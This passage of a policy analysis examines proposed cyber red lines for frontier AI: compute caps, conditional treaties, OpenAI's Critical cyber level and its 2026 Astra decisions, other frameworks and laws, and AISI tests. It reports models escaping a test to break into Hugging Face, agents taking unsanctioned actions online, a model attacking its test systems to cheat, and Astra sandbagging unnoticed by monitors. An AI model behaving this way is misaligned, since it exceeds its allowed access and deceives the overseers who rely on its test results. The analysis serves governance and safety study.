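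In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers restricting systems by capability instead, for example any system that can "autonomously perform cyber attacks at a certain level of capability". He believes such a rule might not need an end date, because it would apply to the danger itself rather than a proxy. But nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that holds up when people try to cheat, and states would disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. Both problems apply to hacking, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, and every government wants better tools for finding its own vulnerabilities.

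Another difficulty, which the drafters don't discuss, is that a cyber test run by rival states could give them a weapon, while a count of FLOP could not. Under Article X of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical staff must give the United States and China all the information they receive or generate. If a model found a zero-day in a widely used operating system during a test, both countries' intelligence services would presumably learn about it, and nothing obliges them to tell the software's maker.

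### How a model below the cap could learn to hack

The usual objection to a compute cap is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a skill that takes more compute than the cap allows today will eventually be achievable below it.

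Suppose a model today needs 10^26 FLOP of training before it can reliably turn software flaws into working exploits. The figure is invented, but it is a reasonable order of magnitude for a leading model. The cap is 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same skill | Legal under a cap of 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | No |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
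| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | No, but only just |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | Yes |

Training the model would become legal after about four years and two months. Inspectors would still monitor a run of that size, so they could pause it if they recognised the model's cyber capability and found it worrying. A little over eight years from now, the compute needed would fall below 10^22 FLOP, and anyone with 16 H100s could train the model in a week without telling anybody.

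Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would make the legal hacking model arrive nearly two years sooner.

Miotti proposes lowering the cap. In this example, the agency would have to divide it by three every year to keep pace, bringing it to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. Sixteen chips could exceed that in under ten days, so inspectors would have to look for small clusters in universities and offices as well as large data centres. Scher and colleagues expect the problem to eventually reach ordinary home computers if nothing slows the trend, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or right.

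That is why the MIRI drafts restrict research as well as training. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3 (also an invented figure), the hacking model in the example would take more than 17 years to become legal instead of four. But they would also ban a large part of computer science, and a government would have to monitor what researchers work on as well as how they use their chips.

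Even that would leave gaps, because some improvements involve no training. Both Miotti and the MIRI drafters recognise that people may discover better ways of prompting an existing model. People may also improve the tools around it. If someone gave an old model better scanning software and let it make ten thousand attempts instead of ten, its hacking results might improve a great deal without any further training.

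The reply shows that a cap can't permanently stop AI from gaining hacking skill. A cap could still be useful, because a four-year delay is far longer than the months that the London scientists seem to have had in mind. Finke also assumes that AI would keep improving under a cap, even one set below the amount of computation that developers commonly use, but he still considers the cap a promising basis for an agreement because states can verify it.

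### Standing caps and conditional treaties

A standing cap applies from the day the treaty takes effect, whatever anyone has found about a particular model. A conditional treaty requires developers to stop only after someone makes a specified finding. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

Under a cap, a developer that wants to train a larger model must persuade the authorities that it is safe, whereas under a conditional treaty, the people who want a halt must show that the condition has been met. If tests miss a dangerous capability, the cap still prohibits training very large models, but under a conditional treaty the developer can keep training.

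A cyber trigger would do different work in each. A standing cap already stops the largest runs, so the trigger would be useful for the smaller ones. It could turn "worrisome" into something specific, and it could tell the authorities when to lower the cap. Article XIII of both MIRI drafts already allows tests of permitted models for that purpose, and the drafters want them to check for dangerous skills in "specific domains", but they leave the domains open. Here is an invented clause that would fill the gap:

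> If a model trained below the cap can break into a practice copy of a power company's network without human direction, the cap falls to half the FLOP used to train that model.

If a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP passed the test, the new cap would be 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The cap would then depend on actual progress in hacking skill rather than an estimate of average progress in AI.

A conditional treaty halts training when one of its conditions is met. If hacking ability is not a condition, it can trigger a halt only as evidence of one that is, such as a loss of control. If it is a condition, it could easily be the first one a model meets. For example, if states had signed a treaty in January 2026 that required a halt once a model could reliably turn known browser flaws into working exploits, Mythos Preview would have met that condition by April.

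The conditional treaty would have stopped Anthropic from training its next model, since Mythos Preview would already have been finished. Defenders could have kept Mythos Preview and used the pause to repair the flaws it had found. A standing cap of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have barred Anthropic from training Mythos Preview, which would have kept it from attackers but also from the people who were using it to fix OpenBSD. Someone who thinks AI will favour defenders in the long run has a reason to prefer the conditional treaty, while doubt that a test will catch the dangerous model in time is a reason to prefer the cap.

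A conditional treaty still requires chip monitoring. Inspectors, registers and cameras have to be in place before a model meets the trigger, because states can't start looking for each other's data centres only then. So although a conditional treaty holds back AI progress less than a cap does, it is perhaps not much less intrusive.

Both kinds of treaty also need terms for restarting, and cyber capability might fit more naturally there. Finke reviewed the major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year cap while a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. One possible test is "preparedness", in which he includes society's resilience to increased cyberattack capabilities. For example, states might raise the cap once hospitals and power companies could withstand attacks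 using the best existing models, even if cyber capability had not been a reason for imposing it.

Finke also considers raising the cap after a period without serious AI incidents, but warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Hacking would be a convenient way to do this, because attackers can hide their identity and a few convincing break-ins would cost little.

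## Have companies or governments adopted a cyber condition that stops development?

OpenAI has had its own written cyber condition for halting development since at least April 2025, in the clause that the Global Call's organisers quote. In August 2026, one of OpenAI's models seemed to reach the level of hacking skill that the clause describes. OpenAI held back some of its training for a few weeks, strengthened its safeguards and released the model on 3 September. Governments have done less. The nearest thing to an official cyber condition on training is in a voluntary European code.

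### The clause in OpenAI's framework

The clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause "severe harm". By its definition, that means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy sets two levels of ability, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. These are the levels for cybersecurity, where "hardened" means well defended:

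| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Secure the model, and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it and against misbehaviour by the model before using it widely inside the company |
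| Critical | Either write working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, "without human intervention" and for many critical systems that are hardened and in real use, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

The Critical level combines a capability condition with a halt to training, whereas the Beijing and Venice statements each had only one of the two. A model can reach this level by writing the exploits, without attacking anyone.

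The Beijing signatories left open whether to judge a model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. Training a model to refuse is therefore not enough to keep it below the Critical level.

This policy also treats hacking the same way as biology, and all three Critical levels carry the same instruction to halt. Nuclear and radiological weapons have no such levels. OpenAI lists them only as a subject for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

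The clause's most obvious weakness is the word "specified". Read literally, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be. Elsewhere, the policy also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a written standard alone shouldn't be enough to resume. But OpenAI also decides whether its safeguards meet that requirement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. No outsider has to agree, whereas under the Venice plan governments could have required independent experts to approve further training.

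OpenAI could also discover that a model is Critical only after most of its training is done. The company must test a model before deploying it, but it tests during training only if its own forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could already be dangerous, and those forecasts could be wrong.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. This exception doesn't mention the halt, but since the halt lasts only until the safeguards are good enough, a lower standard would presumably end it sooner.

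### What OpenAI did when a model got there

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also at that level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a post for general readers, defines the level slightly differently, including models that can "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Such assistance is uplift, which the table in the policy doesn't mention.

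Then came Astra, which OpenAI was still developing in the summer of 2026. The halt, such as it was, went like this:

- After the Hugging Face break-ins in July, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its research systems more secure.
- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
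- On 18 August, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed.) A "significant number" of other jobs involving Astra were also paused.
- On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, the first of its models to get there.
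- On 3 September, it released Astra to the public.

A leading developer stopped some training, and hacking was one of the reasons. None of the scientists' statements or draft treaties had achieved as much by then.

It is harder to say whether the clause itself stopped the training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which was something its models did rather than a level of skill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI might well have done much the same after the break-ins without the framework.

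The pause was also narrower than "halt further development" suggests. On 7 August OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that failed its new security rules, and work that passed could continue. This can be consistent with the clause, because the clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards, and the company announced the new rules on the same day as the finding. On this generous reading, which the wording does not rule out, the required halt could last no time at all.

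OpenAI restarted its large run four days before it formally decided that Astra was Critical. By the time the trigger was officially met, the company was holding back only some smaller experimental runs.

To its credit, OpenAI acted on a suspicion, restricting the work as soon as it couldn't rule out the worse result. A company that wanted to avoid its own clause could have kept training while it gathered more evidence. OpenAI also now devotes considerable computing power to monitoring what its models do and, where it can, their reasoning. It estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

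That last rule is itself a small halt. It stops a single job rather than a whole programme, and it depends on what a model does rather than what it can do. For accidents like the one at Hugging Face, it may be more useful than the clause the campaign quotes.

Governments took no part in these decisions. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. OpenAI found the danger, chose the remedy and decided when it had worked. Segerie had warned about roughly this arrangement when he asked for written terms for lifting a pause.

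### Was Astra really at the Critical level?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the decision. In one, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a goal and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and built an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the public version.

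In a similar test on a hardened operating system, it needed less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the machine.

These results are strong evidence for "without human intervention" but weaker evidence for "many", since the experts' tests produced results for one browser and one operating system, and it is debatable whether a browser counts as a "critical system".

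Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on a broader range of real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", a word on which the definition of Critical depends. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results and kept Astra at High, but OpenAI chose Critical. By then the label did little to slow its work, because most of the safeguards were ready and the big training run had restarted. The choice would have been a better test of the clause in early August, when OpenAI still stood to lose months of training.

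Standard tests were not much help. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because some of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version with 20 recent flaws, and Astra used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had asked it to find.

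A capability condition also works only if models don't hide their skill, as the Beijing signatories recognised in their line on deception. Astra is worse than its predecessor in this respect. When researchers pushed it to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it takes this trend seriously, and stresses that Astra did this under adversarial conditions set up by the testers. This doesn't mean that Astra hid anything in its hacking tests, where it did extremely well. The concern is that a later model could hide its skill and score just under the threshold.

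### Released at the Critical level

The clause didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. OpenAI had written in the change log of its framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability", and it applied that principle to Astra. The model keeps its hacking skill, with safeguards meant to stop people, and the model itself, from misusing that skill.

The ordinary version of Astra completes 2.4 percent of tasks that involve writing an exploit to prove a flaw is real, while the version for defenders approved under a scheme called Daybreak Blue completes 92 percent. Anthropic had done something similar with Fable and Mythos.

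How well the arrangement works depends on the refusals and the monitoring behind them. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In practice, other safeguards would block some of the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI planned these defences around very large disasters, such as a self-spreading exploit in a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international finance costing billions.

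OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face episode. It put models in a copy of the test that had gone wrong, gave them the hardest tasks, and planted chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

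OpenAI fell behind on one promise in the framework. In 2025, it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August and still applied the old definition of Critical when it released Astra two weeks later.

The replacement could be stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Such a requirement resembles the Venice procedure and would apply to every such run, even if no one had found an alarming cyber skill. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

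### Other developers' frameworks

Other developers besides OpenAI have written about stopping development. The comparison below uses the versions they published in 2024 and 2025.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level | Autonomous zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
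| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stops development |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A red line for cyber offence, with an early-warning line below it | Suspends development, deployment or both |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Requires better security, and a safety case before general release |
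| Anthropic | None fixed; cyber operations were a subject to investigate | No automatic halt |

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has the bluntest instruction in the table, "Stop development". Its scenarios included the automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network, and the discovery and exploitation of serious zero-days in popular software before defenders could fix them. However, the instruction applied only if Meta's model would "uniquely" enable such a scenario, so Meta could continue if a competitor's model could already do the same thing. The condition could therefore stop Meta only if it reached the capability first, and in 2026 it was not first.

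The Shanghai framework is the closest to the scientists' texts, with both a red line and a warning line, as the Venice group had wanted. If a model crosses the red line, the framework calls for suspending "development and/or deployment", so a developer could suspend only the release. When the laboratory tested leading models in July 2025, none had crossed even the warning line for cyber offence. Nine months later, Anthropic was withholding a model because of its hacking skill. The warning needs to come earlier, or testers need to check much more often.

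Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, training can continue after a model reaches the cyber threshold. The framework calls for tighter security around the model and a safety case before public release.

Anthropic had a capability threshold for biological weapons in those years but none for hacking. Its policy said it would study hacking capabilities and consider staged releases for models that had them. Its restriction on Mythos Preview, the most famous cyber restriction of the year, was therefore reportedly voluntary. OpenAI did have a rule, but it broadly released its most capable model within a month of first suspecting that the model was Critical.

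### Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento

Companies had promised something like a halt before most of these frameworks existed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite Seoul as evidence that the industry accepts the need for red lines. But the companies could choose their own thresholds, and the commitments did not require one for hacking.

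Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued their own statement at the same summit. They wanted governments and companies to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were a model that helps non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. Cyberattacks were not among the examples. The ministers mentioned manipulation, deception and self-replication as means of evading oversight, but not hacking, which a model might well use.

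The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "cyber offence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adapts the code's definition of cyber offence to mean enabling "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, including on critical systems, for example by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out. The European definition therefore centres on uplift, and an attack need not be autonomous to count.

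A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise has to reduce them first. In principle, a European signatory whose half-trained model would greatly help criminals attack hospitals has to stop training until it has reduced that risk. This is the clearest link between hacking and a training halt in any official text.

The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because each company sets its own acceptable level of risk, subject to review by the EU's AI Office. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses serious risks. These are powers over the market, so they would do little about a model that a company is still training in a data centre in Texas.

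California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the most specific wording. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. A model can cause such an incident by, for example, carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Like the Beijing line, this wording leaves out attacks that criminals direct themselves, but SB 53 adds a numerical threshold for harm. The law does cover models that give people expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction.

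SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model that poses this risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to follow that framework, and to report serious incidents to the state. A developer can be fined up to a million dollars for a violation. A voluntary halt clause could therefore become enforceable if the company includes it in its published framework.

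In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to address California's law and the European code. It described its separate *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If the halt is one of those extra practices, breaking it might embarrass the company without violating the law. Even if the law does cover the halt, a million-dollar penalty would do little to deter a company that could lose far more by delaying a leading model for a week.

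### Governments in 2026, and the deadline

The American export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable in June 2026, which the government later lifted, were much harsher. They restricted access by citizenship, so they cut off a security team at a German hospital as well as any foreign spies, but not an American criminal. They did not stop Anthropic from training more capable models.

The rule is still an important precedent, because it shows that a government can restrict a model within weeks. The scientists had assumed that states would first need new laws or a new international body. But a restriction on foreigners protects one country's advantage, which is not the purpose of a red line, and other governments could hardly adopt it as a common standard.

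The Five Eyes agencies' statement on 22 June was a warning, and the advice Satter reported from it was for defenders. These agencies may be less likely than others to propose a ban on tools for breaking into foreign networks, because their own work includes doing so.

Member states designed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in July, as a forum for discussion that would end in a summary by its chairs. It was not set up to adopt any red line. The summary could include many governments' worries about cyberattacks, but it would not require developers to act on them.

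The Paris declaration of November provides for shutdowns even during training, but it does not specify a finding about a model's hacking ability that would require one. OpenAI's framework specifies such a finding but leaves OpenAI to make it. The nine governments could easily have combined the two by requiring signatories to shut down training when an outside institute finds that a model has reached the framework's Critical cyber level.

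The Global Call's deadline for governments to agree on red lines is the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not concluded an agreement, for hacking or for AI in general. They started further behind on hacking than on some other red lines. When the campaign's organisers drew up their examples in 2025, they cited a US-China understanding on keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions and a text on mass surveillance adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, but they cited no agreement between governments for the cyber example.

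## Which conduct does each wording catch, and could a tester tell?

Until governments agree on a cyber condition, anyone who wants one has to borrow from existing wordings by scientists, campaigners, treaty drafters and OpenAI. The same model can meet the condition in some of these wordings and not in others. Only the Beijing line and OpenAI's Critical level could stop a developer from building a model because of its hacking skill. None of the wordings clearly covers a model that breaks out of a test and enters another company's network without doing damage.

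Testers can already measure whether a model can attack a weakly defended network without help. But most of the wordings also depend on facts that testing a model can't reveal, such as how much money a victim would lose or how quickly software makers fix flaws.

### The wordings side by side

The table shows which kinds of hacking could meet each condition. The compute cap is the 10^24 FLOP limit in all three draft treaties.

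| Wording | Vulnerability discovery | Help to a human attacker | Autonomous attack | Infrastructure harm | What is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing line, 2024 | No | No | Yes, if it could cause serious losses | Only as "equivalent harm" | Any system with the ability, though no procedure for stopping it |
| Global Call, 2025 | No | Possibly, if the agent could disrupt infrastructure | Yes, if it could disrupt infrastructure | Required, as an ability | Uncontrolled release |
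| Global Call, 2026 | Only with exploitation, and only if it outpaces repairs | As in 2025, plus novices stealing login details in bulk | As in 2025, with attacks on hardened infrastructure as a minimum | Required by the first sentence, but not by every addition | Uncontrolled release |
| London thresholds, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided, but a main worry | Undecided | Undecided, but a main worry | Release, for a time |
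| OpenAI's Critical level | Only with working exploits | No | Yes, if the method is new and the target hardened | Not required | Further development, until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Compute cap | No | No | No | No | Training above the cap |

Most of the London row is undecided because, in the text Tsinghua AIR published, the signatories left governments and developers to set the thresholds.

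The compute cap applies according to how much compute is used to train a model, whatever kind of hacking the model can do. It forbids a model that needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, even if that model can only write poetry. A model capable of stealing from banks is still below the cap if its training took 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same test applies to each of the four invented systems that follow, regardless of what the system did. The other five wordings are harder to apply.

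### A model that reports 500 flaws

The first system searches widely used software, finds 500 serious flaws and reports them all to the people who can fix them. Hardly anyone would want to stop this, and most of the wordings wouldn't cover it.

A model that only finds flaws in a power company's software doesn't cross the Beijing line, because finding a flaw doesn't "execute" an attack. The Global Call's 2025 wording doesn't cover it either, because a list of flaws isn't "disrupting" anything. The 2026 wording mentions zero-days, but it covers their "discovery and exploitation", and the "and" excludes a model that only discovers them. The model also falls short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires "functional zero-day exploits". Under the London proposal, the outcome depends on the "thresholds" that governments and developers set. If they set one at the discovery of serious flaws, they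 would delay the model's release.

Now suppose the system sends a working exploit with each report, so that the software's makers can confirm the flaw. That could put it at the Critical level, as long as the flaws range from minor to severe and lie in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI would then have to halt further development, at least until it had specified the safeguards, although the model had only become more useful to defenders.

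A drawback of a capability condition is that it can't take account of a system's good behaviour, because it covers what the system could do for future users as well as what it has already done.

### A theft that a novice approves

The second system helps a novice steal 40 million dollars from a company. It plans each step, explains it and waits for the novice to approve.

The loss is "serious" on any sensible reading, so whether the theft crosses the Beijing line depends on "autonomously". If approving a step counts as directing it, the theft was not autonomous. But the Beijing line is about what a system is "able to" do, and a tester could check this by repeating the attack on a practice network, replacing the novice with a script that types "yes" at each approval prompt. If the attack still succeeds, the novice contributed only consent, and the model crosses the line. If it fails because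 somebody had to phone the company and impersonate its finance director, the model may not cross it.

The Beijing line omits help to human attackers, but it covers more than it seems to, because a model that can guide a complete beginner through a whole theft can probably carry out the theft on its own. The omission matters more for skilled criminals, who can do most of the difficult parts themselves and may need the model for only one.

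Neither version of the Global Call's example clearly covers the theft. Whether the 2025 wording applies again depends on what "disrupting" means, because the company lost money but no essential service stopped. The 2026 additions mention novices, but only for "mass" social engineering that collects login details "at scale", whereas this theft involved tricking one well-chosen accountant.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in two ways. The first requires zero-day exploits "without human intervention", but a theft like this may not need a zero-day. The second requires "novel" strategies, and most thieves use stolen passwords and familiar tricks, so the model is probably below Critical, though it could well be High. The amount stolen is also tiny by the standards of OpenAI's policy, which concerns losses of hundreds of billions of dollars; 5,000 such thefts would total $200 billion.

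The London signatories were worried about this kind of attacker, so they would presumably want a threshold that covers the model. But they chose "pre-deployment" testing and a delayed release as the response, and neither is possible once a novice is using the model to rob a company.

### A water plant in a laboratory

The third system has never left its developer's computers. During a test it disables a replica of a hardened water plant, unaided.

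Of the four, this one crosses the Beijing line most clearly. The line covers what a system is "able" to do, so it applies even though no real town lost its water. Cutting off a town's water would surely count as "equivalent harm".

The system complies with both versions of the Global Call's example because they refer to "release" and this system isn't being released, although the 2026 wording describes an attack very like this one. The London thresholds would almost certainly cover a model like this too, but "delayed release" requires nothing more of a developer that isn't releasing it.

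OpenAI's definition is hard to apply here. One plant is not "many" systems, so the attack doesn't meet the first criterion. The second again requires something "novel". If the model combined well-known techniques, as a competent human attacker might, its developer could argue that the strategy wasn't new. OpenAI includes the word because new methods are "unpredictable and scarce" and so generally pose the most serious threat, but a familiar attack would harm the people left without water just as much. If the strategy was new, OpenAI's clause would halt further development. Among these texts, it is the only clause under which a finding of this kind directly triggers a response.

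### A break-in without damage

The fourth system leaves its test environment and enters another firm's network but does no damage there. This case resembles the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the incident involved models whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test.

The break-in probably falls outside the Beijing line, because the victim's only "losses" would be investigators' fees, which would be hard to call a serious financial loss for most companies. The break-in is a good reason to test whether the model could do worse, but it doesn't show that the model could. Neither version of the Global Call's example covers the break-in, because both refer to a "release", and an escape isn't a release in the ordinary sense. The victim may not be critical infrastructure either. The London proposal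 doesn't cover the break-in because delaying a "release" does nothing about an escape during testing.

Whether a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level probably depends on the word "hardened", and the real incident suggests how the company would apply it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke in, and weeks later OpenAI still described it as High, not Critical.

The World Economic Forum's "No breaking into computer systems" would cover the fourth system immediately, because the wording requires neither damage nor a release. Such conduct is not rare. In late July, agents in a British government test took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, without success or known harm, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quoted.

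### What testers can measure now

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested those agents. It has published some of the most useful evidence on what models can do alone, and it uses two kinds of test.

The simpler kind is a set of short, self-contained tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out how a program works without its source code. There are 95 tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent.

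AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 4.7 months. That figure seems fairly robust even so, since leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

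The test is too easy to measure the limits of the best models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, although AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. When AISI removed the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the length of task the model could complete. A test like this can confirm that a model has passed a threshold but can't show by how much.

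The harder kind of test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must link many steps into one attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, so it is closer to the invented water plant. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI had already reported test results for an earlier version of the same model, so a verdict about a named model can go out of date without a new product announcement.

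Both ranges are much easier than a real target. The networks are small, and the model starts with access that somebody else has already gained. AISI acknowledges elsewhere that the ranges also have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. It is developing harder ranges with active defences.

OpenAI's tests of Astra had the opposite strengths. Its experts tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but the model had to break into one piece of software, not take over an organisation. Success in both AISI's ranges and OpenAI's exploit tests does not show that a model can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended water plant, which is what the Global Call's 2026 wording describes.

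### Phrases that a test could settle

"Autonomously" and "without human intervention" are the easiest phrases to test because testers can record everything a person contributes, but a drafter still has to decide which contributions count. If someone else gains the initial access, as in AISI's ranges, the model has carried out most of an attack alone but not the "full kill-chain" in the Global Call's wording.

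"Capable of disrupting" is harder because it needs a success rate. Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in three attempts out of ten. Is that capable? Suppose an attacker can try ten times, each attempt has a 30 percent chance, and a failure costs nothing. The chance that at least one attempt works is:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

If the plant's staff notice the first failure and disconnect the system, the attacker gets only one attempt, and the chance of success stays at 30 percent. So the same model could be almost certain to succeed against one plant and likely to fail against another. The difference is how alert the defenders are, and AISI's ranges have no defenders.

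Showing that a model is not capable is even harder. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 ten-attempt tests. To be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below one percent, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on a range, so 300 attempts could take 30 billion tokens.

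Even 300 failures might only reflect poor testing. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs could bring out more. AISI found that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Refusals can also hide ability. In its biology tests, OpenAI makes a cautious upper estimate by counting each refusal as a correct answer, which raised Astra's score on one test from 63 to 90 percent.

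All this makes a capability condition much easier to prove met than unmet, although the Beijing signatories wanted developers to prove it unmet.

Testers could apply "hardened" only if it were defined. If it meant "able to resist a skilled attacker", no attack could ever meet the condition, because any success would show that the target wasn't hardened. A drafter would have to list features instead, such as every available security update, separate passwords for control systems, and trained staff watching for intruders. The list would need regular revision, since a system that was well defended in 2024 may be an easy target for the models of 2026. Testers also need to check the target as carefully as the model, as OpenAI's experts learned from their incomplete copy of a browser.

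### Phrases that need evidence from elsewhere

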